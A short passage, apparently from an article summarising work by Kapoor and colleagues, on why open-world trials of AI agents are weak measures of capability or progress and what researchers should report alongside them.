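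The trial shows that an agent could publish a simple app, but not how often it would succeed or whether another model would do better. A model that has a 10% chance of success can produce an impressive demonstration if researchers happen to see the successful attempt. Chance differences between runs can exceed the differences between models, and human help makes it harder to tell how much the agent achieved alone. Experts must also spend time judging the work, and they may miss errors in records that run to hundreds of millions of tokens.

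Repeating an open-world evaluation a year later does not cleanly measure progress either, because the internet will by then contain more information about the task, possibly including an account of the previous attempt. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose using these evaluations to supplement benchmarks. They recommend that researchers state what skill they intend to measure, release the agent's records, and report costs and human interventions. Researchers who can afford repeated attempts should also report how often the agent succeeds.
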